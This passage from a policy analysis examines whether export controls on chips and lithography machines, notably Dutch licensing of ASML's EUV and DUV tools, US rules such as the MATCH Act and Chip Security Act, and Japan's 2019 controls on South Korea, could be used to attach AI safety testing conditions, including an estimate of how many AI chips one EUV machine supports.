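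The AI diffusion rule doesn't show that such a limit works, because companies never had to comply with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued two days before the May compliance date, the department said it would not enforce the rule and would formally withdraw it later. It objected to the burden on companies and to the diplomatic harm of "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* shows that the data-centre conditions were still in the published regulations in August 2026. If the United States found the diplomatic harm too great, a smaller country should expect at least as much resistance from the companies and governments it tries to bind.

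The American scheme also had a legal advantage that the Dutch lack. American export rules cover advanced AI chips after they have changed hands, so the bureau could set terms for the data-centre company directly, without needing Nvidia to pass them on, and revoke the company's status if it broke them.

#### The H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range AI chip, to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began considering applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, and could ship to China and Macau no more than half as many chips as they shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the applicant had to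 list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample of each batch before export.

That last requirement resembles outside testing, but the laboratory checked only that the chips were no faster than the exporter claimed. Every term served American security or supply. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the bureau kept its presumption of refusal for chips going to China from third countries. At the same time, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent import duty on certain advanced chips. Because the exports had to leave from the United States, the government could collect the duty when the chips arrived from Taiwan.

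In practice, the arrangement lasted less than a year. Beijing had been turning away most of the chips to build demand for its own industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said this raised doubts about the future of the licensing deal. Buyers under a Dutch condition could in principle also refuse to buy, though TSMC and Nvidia have no domestic substitute that their governments want to promote as Beijing does.

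The day before Kress's announcement, Washington issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News reports that operators will have to certify that they have no such customers. This is the closest American parallel to the cloud link of the test condition, because supply depends on whom the data centre serves after buying the chips. However, the rules impose a security condition rather than a safety one, and a certificate about customers' nationality is simpler to verify than one about testing. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cost Nvidia 44 to 62 billion dollars in data-centre revenue next year, which suggests how much a condition this far down the chain can affect sales.

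#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and signals from the chip. Rehman objects that periodic inspections give operators time to hide chips, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. The same applies to any Dutch inspection scheme.

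The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's site, reported that the bill was likely to enter the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

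The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing.

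The Act would create a security condition, but it would help the Dutch less than its subject suggests. It covers chips that go abroad, whereas the largest American developers train many of their models at home. It also could not be used to switch off a developer's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's function.

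### Could an ally write its own foreign direct product rule?

An ally could avoid depending on contracts by claiming legal authority over chips made abroad with its technology. The EU would need new legislation for this. China already followed the American example on 9 October 2025 with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) calls it China's first use of a foreign direct product rule.

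The notice covered certain magnets and certain materials used to deposit thin films on chips, when companies outside China made them with Chinese rare earths. Exporters needed a Chinese licence if the listed rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of an item's value, whereas the ordinary American de minimis threshold is 25 per cent. The notice also covered goods that foreign companies made using Chinese rare-earth technology. China would decide case by case on licences for work on advanced chips and on AI with potential military uses.

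It had its own flow-down mechanism, under which a seller had to give the buyer a signed declaration stating what percentage of the product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. The declaration required the buyer to get a Chinese licence before exporting the product, or any new product in which the controlled content exceeded 0.1 per cent of the value, and to give a similar declaration to the next buyer. Under these terms, a lithography machine worth 200 million euros could need a Chinese licence if its magnets contained more than 200,000 euros' worth of the listed materials.

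The Dutch could copy the form of this declaration, but not its legal force. Under the Chinese scheme, every company along the chain would have owed a duty directly to the Chinese government, whereas a Dutch declaration passed down the chain by contract would leave each company answerable only to its supplier.

China never applied the rule to foreign-made goods, although that part was due to start on 1 December 2025. Trump responded to the notice by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S.-China Trade War Heating Up Again*. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Beijing suspended the measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while trade talks continued (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The rule has served as a bargaining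 tool, and nobody yet knows whether foreign companies would have obeyed it or whether Chinese officials could have traced such small amounts of material through so many products.

A European rule could require European consent before anyone sold an advanced AI chip made with European lithography equipment to a buyer not on the approved list. This rule would be easier to trace because every leading AI chip depends on ASML's machines, so officials would not need to measure percentages. They could enforce it against companies with European offices, assets and customers, including Nvidia and the big cloud companies.

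A European rule would be politically awkward because it would make the same kind of claim over American companies that Europe has resisted from the United States. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions because they apply outside the United States, and the Dutch government has objected to American claims over ASML's sales. Other member states would also have to agree to the rule, so the Netherlands could not adopt it alone.

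### How many AI chips depend on one machine

The Dutch can refuse a machine if TSMC will not accept the condition, so it matters how many chips that refusal would cost. The number depends on how many wafer exposures the machine performs in a year, how many exposures each wafer needs, and how many good chips each wafer yields:

chips per year = (wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × share of rated output achieved) ÷ exposures per wafer × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip

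A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Many leading AI chips combine two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of that size. The rated speed is ASML's published figure. The other inputs below are assumptions, and their ranges are wide because chipmakers keep the real values secret. A machine produces less than its rated output because it stops for maintenance and many layers need more light than the rating is based on.

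| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed (wafers per hour) | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Share of rated output over a year | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Exposures per year | 0.6 million | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Finished wafers per year | 24,000 | 50,000 | 107,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Two-die AI chips per year | 0.4 million | 1.0 million | 2.7 million |

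In the middle case, one machine can print about 2 million large dies a year, enough for about a million chips with two dies each. An H100 has one such die, and OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

But refusing one machine would deprive AI developers of far fewer than a million chips. TSMC would still have its other machines, and would probably put AI chips ahead of phone chips because they are more profitable. If memory or packaging were already limiting production, as memory was at the end of 2025, losing the lithography capacity might not reduce the supply of AI chips at all for a time. The estimate also leaves out the EUV exposures used to make the memory. It is an upper limit on the loss from one refusal, and the actual loss would approach it only if the Dutch withheld many machines.

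AI developers would also notice no effect until about a year after the missed delivery. A new EUV machine might take six months to install and test, a wafer another three or four to pass through the factory, and the finished chips two to four more to reach a working data centre. ASML would immediately lose the sale, worth roughly 200 million euros.

### Spare parts and servicing

Withholding parts for machines already in Taiwan would give faster leverage than withholding new machines. Tin from the light source fouls the mirror that collects the light, and other parts wear out, so TSMC needs regular replacements. If a shortage of parts cut the output of 100 machines by 10 per cent, TSMC would lose as much capacity as if the Dutch had withheld ten new machines. The loss would begin when TSMC's stocks of parts ran out, and chips would become scarcer perhaps five to eight months later. Withholding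 new machines would take longer to affect supply, because those machines would first have had to be installed.

A licence for a new machine gives the Dutch one chance to set terms, before TSMC has sold any chips made with it. But parts leave the Netherlands throughout the machine's life, so officials could also review TSMC's compliance each time a parts licence came up for renewal.

Their control would be incomplete. ASML's engineers could keep working at TSMC even if the parts did not arrive, because EU law exempts basic maintenance. A Dutch licence would not cover parts that ASML already kept in Taiwan, or replacement parts for the light source that Cymer shipped directly from San Diego to Taiwan. TSMC could also build up a stockpile once it saw the risk.

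Withholding parts for machines sold without safety terms would be a drastic step. TSMC bought those machines expecting support, and ASML's other customers would wonder whether they could lose support too. A court would also find it easier to call the measure disproportionate, because it would penalize past purchases to influence companies that had never dealt with ASML.

The Dutch could avoid much of this by stating in each new licence that the supply of parts for the machine depends on keeping the safety terms, so that TSMC knew this when it bought the machine. Their leverage would then start with one machine among the many that TSMC owns, and grow only as TSMC added new machines and retired old ones.

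## The Dutch controls on lithography machines, 2019 to 2026

The Dutch government has never put a safety condition on a lithography machine, but since 2019 it has argued with Washington over which machines ASML may sell to China. That dispute is the best evidence of how a small country that controls a chokepoint behaves when its senior ally wants something different. It is mainly relevant to the endurance premise and, since Congress took up a new bill in 2026, also to the no-override premise.

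### From EUV to DUV

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials objected, and in 2019 the Dutch government withheld permission for the shipment. ASML has never sent an EUV machine to China. The decision probably cost the company little, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel wanted the few machines it could build.

Chinese factories could still print fine layers with several passes of an immersion DUV machine. These machines had come off the international control list in 2014, so ASML needed no licence to sell them. Each extra pass needs more etching and deposition, and American companies sold much of the equipment for both. According to Dylan, the Dutch have long complained that the Netherlands gave up its EUV sales to China while American tools helped Chinese companies manage without EUV.

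In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on 11 types of American equipment used to make advanced chips, and urged its allies to do the same. The American toolmaker Lam Research suffered most. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said publicly that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and that the US government saw the new rules as "a down payment". In November the Dutch trade minister, Schreinemacher, gave "Because the Americans need us too" as her reason for asserting her country's sovereignty in the talks.

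President Biden raised the DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch to limit exports of the machines to China. Neither government has published the deal, so outsiders cannot check what each side promised or by when.

### The order of June 2023 and the rush to ship

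The Dutch order of June 2023 required ASML to obtain a licence to export its best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, from 1 September. That month, the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them to China until January 2024. Chinese chipmakers knew they would soon lose access to these machines. ASML reportedly delivered 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

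China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and its share of immersion DUV sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent. For a few months, the order therefore had the opposite effect to the one Washington wanted.

American officials found out late but reacted quickly. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. One former US official told Dylan that Wennink blamed the Dutch government. The number of machines had also surprised the Dutch government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink that month. Another former US official recalled that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

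By the time the Dutch government revoked part of a licence at the start of January 2024, the licences had little time left to run, and most of the machines that Chinese customers had hurried to buy had probably already shipped.

### The extensions of 2024 and 2025

Meanwhile, the United States had stopped relying on Dutch licensing for the next models down, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It claimed authority over their export from November 2023 until the Netherlands added them to its own control list in September 2024.

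| Date | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Presses for a halt to an EUV sale | Withholds the EUV licence |
| October 2022 | Controls 11 types of American equipment | No new controls |
| January 2023 | Reaches unpublished deal | Reaches unpublished deal |
| June to September 2023 | Waits for the Dutch order | Requires licences for the best DUV machines, then grants some until January |
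| October to November 2023 | Claims authority over mid-range DUV machines | Continues to allow shipments of the best models |
| January 2024 | Has asked for shipments to stop | Revokes part of a licence |
| September 2024 | Gives up its claim over mid-range machines shipped from the Netherlands | Lists those machines |
| December 2024 | Adds foreign direct product rules, with the Netherlands exempt | No new controls |
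| April 2025 | No matching step | Adds inspection and deposition tools |
| November 2025 | No matching step | Moves the best DUV machines to the EU list |

American officials also wanted ASML to stop maintaining the machines it had already sold in China. The Dutch government instead kept deciding on spare parts and servicing case by case, and in 2026 it was still refusing to impose a general ban.

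The controls did not end ASML's business in China. In 2024 China accounted for 70 per cent of the company's immersion DUV sales, because the restrictions covered only particular models and customers. For 2025, Manufacturing Dive reports that China accounted for about 30 per cent of ASML's total sales of 32.7 billion euros, while NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* gives 33 per cent. The figures probably differ because one counts all revenue and the other only machines. On the lower figure, Chinese customers spent nearly 10 billion euros.

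ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, mostly because other customers are buying much more. Its sales reached a record 11.7 billion euros in the third quarter, according to Quell, and its net profit was 5 billion, up from 2.1 billion a year before. If sales continued at that rate, a fifth of a year's total would be about 9.4 billion euros, so China's share could fall without a large drop in what Chinese customers pay.

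### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan examined whether controlling ASML had given the Netherlands leverage, defined as the ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions through the risk that the middle power will withhold something. Dylan chose the Netherlands because it is the middle power most likely to have a chokepoint strong enough to produce leverage, so finding none there would count against the idea everywhere else. Dylan interviewed senior former US and Dutch officials who had taken part in the negotiations and coded their answers on whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline without American pressure, where Dutch leverage came from, and why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner.

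On the first question, the interviews supported the conclusion that they would not have. The answers to the second were more favourable to the Dutch. Officials from both countries recognised that ASML mattered. They also mentioned factors unrelated to owning a chokepoint, such as a small group of Dutch officials who knew the technology well enough to argue with their American counterparts, and the personal attention of Rutte and the national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen. The government and ASML worked so closely that they joined calls with the Americans together.

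The foreign direct product rule would have let the Commerce Department claim authority over ASML's DUV machines without any Dutch order. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said that using it would have been very easy, but "we just chose not to". Some feared that allies would respond by designing American parts out of their products, but the main reason for not using the rule was concern for the alliance. Biden had promised to repair relations with allies, and Sullivan has said publicly that the administration preferred working with them to coercing them. After the sales surge of 2023, several of the former officials thought they should have pushed harder and sooner.

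The former US officials knew the Dutch could stop EUV deliveries, but none cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch "have not been prepared to show". Another found it hard to see the Dutch winning a cycle of retaliation. Dylan concludes that ASML gives the Dutch little leverage on its own, because American chip design and American content throughout the supply chain let Washington escalate further than they can.

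These findings warrant some caution. Dylan published them as a preview of a forthcoming paper after a few weeks of research, and the sample is small. The interviewees have left office, and some had come to see the decisions they were describing as too soft. American officials also have a reason to remember their restraint as generosity, since few negotiators like to say that a country of 18 million people deterred them. But several of them criticised their own administration for moving too slowly, and fear of retaliation would have been a convenient excuse for that.

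A more basic limit of the case is that the Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines from American companies or TSMC. The American officials' lack of fear therefore reflects a judgement that the Dutch would not do it, and is weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had made the threat. A test condition in a licence would itself be a threat to withhold machines, so American officials would have to take it more seriously than a possibility that no Dutch minister had raised.

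### The case for Dutch influence

Dylan sets out and rejects a more flattering account of the Dutch position that the same events can support. The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022, before the Dutch had promised anything. One former official described those controls as a "bet" that would quickly bring the Dutch to agreement. The controls also addressed the Dutch complaint about American etching and deposition tools.

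The timing also favoured ASML, which stood to earn a good deal from each month of delay. The Dutch licence requirement took effect nearly a year after the American controls, and the government stopped shipments of the best machines to some Chinese customers about 15 months after them. Even the American claim over mid-range machines may have suited the Dutch government, since it allowed ministers to tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice.

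Dylan answers that the United States would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it had expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. That is probably true, but a government can want a policy for its own reasons and still choose its timing or scope to please an ally. Estevez and the former officials said pleasing an ally was part of the purpose.

The reply about the delay is stronger in one respect. According to Dylan, the two governments had agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so the delay was planned and does not show that the Dutch were holding out. But the governments may have bargained over the timetable itself. If the Americans wanted the controls at once and accepted September, the Dutch had won a concession, and only the unpublished deal could show whether that happened. The licences for the autumn of 2023 are better evidence against Dutch influence, because the Dutch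 government cut them short soon after Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping.

Dutch ministers took back the decision on mid-range machines from the United States after less than ten months, which exposed them to Chinese anger again. If they had mainly wanted someone to blame, they could have left those machines under American control. The idea that the Dutch welcomed having the United States to blame therefore fits the first months better than what followed.

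The evidence suggests that the Dutch influenced when and how the controls came, and whether servicing stopped. It does not show that they could keep selling a type of machine once Washington had decided to end the sales. Dutch officials got much of their influence from expertise and from an American administration that valued the alliance, which makes it less durable than a technical monopoly. A different administration, or Congress, might care less about allied consent.

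### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, which would leave much less room for this kind of bargaining. Its sponsors argue that Chinese companies use front companies to get around controls on individual firms, and that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). In 2022, American officials had offered this restraint as a down payment. Four years later, the sponsors were complaining about it on behalf of companies such as Lam Research. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

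As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give senior Commerce and State Department officials 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and Chinese plants it covers. They would start negotiating with allies immediately. By day 150, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had put matching controls in place, or name the countries that had not.

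If a country had not complied, the Commerce Department would have to write regulations claiming American authority over that country's covered machines and their components. Under the bill, officials could control the foreign machine directly or restrict what the ally may do with essential components already under American authority. For ASML, the obvious component is Cymer's light source for EUV machines, and American parts in DUV machines could serve the same purpose.

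The bill's deadline is 150 days. Officials can extend it once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defence and energy agree and the ally is already taking verifiable steps to adopt controls at least as strict. This is why reports also mention 240 days. If Congress passed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the full extension. In 2023 the Dutch published their order about five months after their deal with Sullivan and brought it into force about seven months after the deal. A willing Dutch government could therefore probably meet the longer deadline but might miss the shorter one.

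The controls that allies would have to match go well beyond the Dutch ones:

- They would cover every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay. The threshold of 1.50 nanometres, and the later one of 2.40, would no longer matter.
- They would apply to the whole of China, with a policy of refusing licences. Existing plants that belong to companies from elsewhere, such as Samsung's, would be exempt.
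- Plants that make advanced chips in China, and any that belong to Huawei, Hua Hong or several other named Chinese firms, would face a ban on all equipment with any American link, including a single chip presumed to have been made with American technology.
- ASML and other toolmakers could not service equipment in those plants, and "servicing" would include remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

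According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the MATCH Act would automatically cover subsidiaries that a Chinese company set up later, whereas today officials decide on each one. The bill would therefore bind the American executive branch as well as the allies. Biden's officials could choose not to use the foreign direct product rule, but the Act would require their successors to apply American controls once the deadline had passed.

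The servicing provision would have the quickest effect. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, some experts think the tools in Chinese factories would stop working within a year without resident engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The provision would also cover the machines that ASML shipped during the rush of 2023. As introduced, it could apply even to countries that had complied. If Japan missed the deadline and the Netherlands met it, ASML's engineers could still need American licences to work in the listed Chinese plants, at least until officials lifted the requirement for Dutch goods.

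An ally that adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted. If the ally later weakened its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding that the ally had done so. The Act would expire after five years. It would not forbid the test condition, because it would set a minimum strictness for allies' controls but no maximum, and its list of countries of concern does not include Taiwan. But enacting it would show that Congress is willing to overrule an ally's export decisions by law, and to use American components to do it.

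### The defence bill and the Dutch campaign

The MATCH Act's best route to becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it to that bill, along with the Chip Security Act and a measure restricting sales of AI chips (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version on 22 July, and the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

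Dutch ministers had started lobbying by then. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described a visit to Washington in late June as the second by cabinet members in a short period. The campaign became much more intense in the autumn. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. That is the worst case, since ASML could perhaps still sell simpler machines to Chinese companies the bill does not name. IO+'s *ASML klem tussen VS en China door MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to 9 billion dollars in revenue was at stake.

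The same day, the lower house called on Congress not to pass the bill in its current form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament then wrote to American lawmakers in early December, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had made a similar point in October, saying that limits on sales would only speed up Chinese efforts to build rival machines. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

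On 8 December the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, disputed the bill's central premise, arguing that ASML's exports would not give China a technological advantage (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act* (2026)). That argument is in tension with the government's 2024 order, which required licences for the mid-range machines because advanced chips can end up in weapons. Ministers can reply that they object to a general ban, not to checking each sale, but that is a narrower argument than Heinen's.

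The Dutch have also sought European support. Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The Dutch government was using visits, letters and argument, and none of its reported moves involved a threat to withhold EUV machines, spare parts or anything else American companies need. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government was also preparing for the bill to pass.

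The bill's prospects in Washington changed within a week. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed. Faisal also reported that negotiators had kept the 150 days but softened the servicing ban, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

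Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported doubts from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator. Gallego considered the bill too broad and said it might miss the defence package if Congress could not amend it in time. These reports are compatible, since party leaders can agree to include a bill before anyone has settled its wording. As of 8 December, Congress had not passed the MATCH Act, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, so a postponement would give the Dutch more time without removing the threat.

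Dutch lobbying may have helped soften the servicing rule, but American toolmakers, Japan and some senators also had reasons to want changes, and no published account of the negotiations shows whose objections mattered.

### How independent the Dutch were

The Netherlands had legal independence for most of the period. It withheld the EUV licence, wrote the 2023 order and revoked licences under its own authority, and the American rule on mid-range machines interrupted that independence for less than ten months. If the MATCH Act passed and the Netherlands complied, Dutch officials would still sign the refusals but would have no choice about them. If it did not comply, ASML would need American permission as well as Dutch. Neither outcome would satisfy the cabinet, which holds that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China.

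The Dutch government's motives were mixed. It has given three aims for its controls: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependencies, and preserving the country's technological lead. These are plausible, and Dylan agrees that the Dutch view of China had hardened. But Dutch strategy had concentrated on reducing dependence on Chinese imports, and the export controls came when Washington wanted them. The resistance of 2026 is clearer evidence of the Dutch government's own preference, which is to license sales of older machines and keep servicing them.

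Dutch staying power is harder to judge because the Dutch gave way on some points and held firm on others. They held out longest on servicing, which they still controlled at the end of 2026. On the machines themselves, they moved towards the American position each time, after a delay. That record would be discouraging for the test condition even if the two situations were alike, and most of the differences between them make a safety condition harder to sustain.

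When the Dutch resisted stricter controls, they were defending sales that ASML, a Dutch company, wanted to make and was lobbying to protect. The cabinet could get its way by leaving its rules unchanged. With the test condition, the Dutch would be demanding a change, and ASML, TSMC and the American companies that buy TSMC's chips would probably oppose it. Washington, which asked the Dutch for help against a rival in the DUV case, would be defending its own industry.

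ASML's changing sales sharpen this contrast. China accounts for a fifth of the company's revenue, so a dispute over Chinese sales puts less of its income at risk than it did in 2024. The customers replacing China include the factories that make AI chips, so ASML's boom means the Dutch could withhold more, but would also lose more by doing so.

Delay would also have a different effect. While the Dutch and American governments negotiated over DUV machines in 2023, ASML shipped them to China at a record rate. If the two governments spent a year arguing over the test condition, ASML could not deliver new EUV machines to TSMC's plants in Taiwan until TSMC signed the terms or Dutch ministers waived them.

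## Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019 and on chipmaking tools in 2023

In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing on three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, another American ally, during a dispute between the two countries. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export chipmaking tools after talks with the United States, which wanted to keep them from China. The Dutch controls also followed American requests, so the South Korean case is better evidence of what an ally can do with a chokepoint on its own initiative.

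### Three materials and a court ruling

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for each contract to sell three materials to South Korea. A single bulk licence had previously covered repeated shipments. Officials could take up to 90 days to decide on an application, although Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, expected approval of harmless sales to take 40 to 50. Exports could continue under licence, but Korean factories could no longer be sure when their supplies would arrive.

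Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea covered hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, photoresist, and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic used in flexible displays. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, cite Japanese press estimates of Japan's share of world output of these materials. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, use customs data to give Japan's share of South Korea's imports of them. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, report when Japan began approving sales again.

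| Material | Japan's share of world output (press estimates) | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Approvals resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 70% of the etching grade | 32% | Mid-November 2019 for the liquid form |
| Photoresist | About 90% | 88% | August 2019 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 90% | 21% | September 2019 |

The two sets of shares differ mainly because customs categories are broad. South Korea bought most of its hydrogen fluoride from China, but the Chinese product was too crude for advanced chips. Japanese companies bought crude Chinese hydrogen fluoride and purified it, so Japan's chokepoint in turn depended on Chinese supplies. The new rules on photoresist mainly covered the kind used with EUV machines, and that kind made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by weight.

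In August the Japanese cabinet also took South Korea off its list of trusted trade partners, effective 28 August. Officials could then demand a licence for almost any product they thought might end up in weapons. Haggard and Kim cite Korean estimates that about half of South Korea's imports from Japan could have come under one control or the other. Japan never used these wider powers.

METI said that trust between the two governments had broken down and that it had found cases of poor export management in South Korea, but it did not describe those cases. Hydrogen fluoride is used to make the nerve agent sarin, so concern about where it went was reasonable in principle. But in 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War, and Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled the matter. Yoshihide Suga,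 the government's chief spokesman, denied that the controls were retaliation, but according to the South China Morning Post he also justified them by pointing to Seoul's failure to resolve the labour dispute before a summit in June.

The United States did not ask for the controls and took no trade measures against them. American officials urged the two allies to settle, and chip industry associations wrote to both governments about the risk to supplies. Washington pressed harder after Seoul announced in August 2019 that it would end an agreement with Japan on sharing military intelligence, which the United States valued for monitoring North Korea. Under that pressure, South Korea suspended its decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to lapse. Japan in turn agreed to resume talks on export controls, which the two ministries held in December and the following March.

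### The effect on trade

Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect of the controls by comparing Japan's sales of each material to South Korea with its sales of the same material elsewhere and of related products to South Korea. Relative to that benchmark, hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea fell by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, and they were still far below the benchmark in 2021. To check whether the fall could have been chance, Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time treating some other product or destination as the controlled one. The actual fall was outside the range that contained 90 per cent of the results from these repetitions.

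They found no clear fall in photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. But the customs category for photoresist is so broad that sales of EUV photoresist could have stopped completely without much effect on the total, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Japan did, however, approve photoresist sales within weeks, and in December 2019 it restored three-year bulk licences for some of them.

The damage to South Korean chipmakers is harder to measure. Chip exports dipped in the last quarter of 2019, but the memory market was slumping at the time. Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the chip sector's profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. In a September 2019 survey of 1,051 South Korean manufacturers, nearly 78 per cent expected no effect, although 60 per cent of the chipmakers expected disruption among their subcontractors.

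Makioka and Zhang also found a steep but brief fall in South Korean purchases of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany. They suggest that chipmakers postponed buying machines because they were unsure they could get the chemicals needed to run them. A few large orders can swing these figures, so the estimated fall of more than 97 per cent from each country is a poor guide to the lasting loss. The mechanism is plausible, however, and it means that one ally's controls can reduce the sales of another ally's companies.

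### Replacing the Japanese suppliers

South Korea's government reacted within weeks. In August 2019 it named 100 strategic products, including the three materials, and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to make them at home. It raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion in 2020. By January 2020 a Korean company, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and in September Samsung said it had begun using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its process. The American company DuPont announced a $28 million photoresist plant in South Korea.

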